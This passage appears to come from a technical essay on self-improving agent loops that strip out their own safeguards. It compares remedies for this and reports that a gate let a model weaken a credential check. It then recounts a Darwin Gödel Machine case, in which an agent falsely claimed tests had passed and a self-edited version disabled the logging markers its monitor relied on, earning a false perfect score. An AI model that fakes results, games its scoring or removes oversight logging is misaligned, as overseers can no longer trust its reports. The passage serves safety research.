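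The other remedy tests each candidate with one safeguard removed at a time, and accepts it only if every reduced version stays within the harm limit. In the file-clearing example, this gate accepts the deletion of C, because A and B are each sufficient alone. It then rejects the deletion of B, because removing A as well would leave no safeguard, so the agent keeps both A and B.

In AppWorld, none of the six loops with this gate became unsafe, although four ended with one spare safeguard instead of two. Each reduced version had only 30 test runs, and a version that causes harm 10% of the time would pass such a test 18% of the time. The gate also checks only whether a safeguard is present, not how it is worded. In all three loops where a language model could rewrite freely, the gate let it weaken the credential check.

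Both remedies reduce task success when safeguards slow the agent down. In the three-step version of OpsSim, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six loops safe and lowered success by 5 points compared with keep-if-better. Testing with each safeguard removed also kept all six safe, but lowered success by 35 points because it preserved three safeguards. Freezing is the better choice if the designer knows which safeguard matters most, while testing with each safeguard removed makes more sense if the designer doesn't know or expects to change models.

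### The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing logs

A search can also remove the means of measuring a property. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports a case where nobody planted the deletion. The agent's language model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result without calling any tool, such as a statement that all the tests had passed when it had not run them. The researchers had the agent rewrite its own code to fix this, and scored each version from 0 to 2 on three coding tasks.

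To detect the fake calls, the agent's code inserted special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. One version reached the perfect score of 2 after only two modifications, because it had stopped logging the markers that the detector looked for, although its instructions forbade changing them. The best version that didn't exploit the score reached 1.67.

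The perfect score was a false pass. Once the edit had removed the markers, fake tool calls no longer lowered the score, so later edits could have made the problem worse and still passed.

The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agent, and they found that this kind of exploit was more common when they left it visible. Hiding the code was not enough here, because the detector depended on logging that the agent could still edit. Google's circle-packing tutorial uses a safer arrangement, in which the search cannot change the scoring code or anything that code needs.
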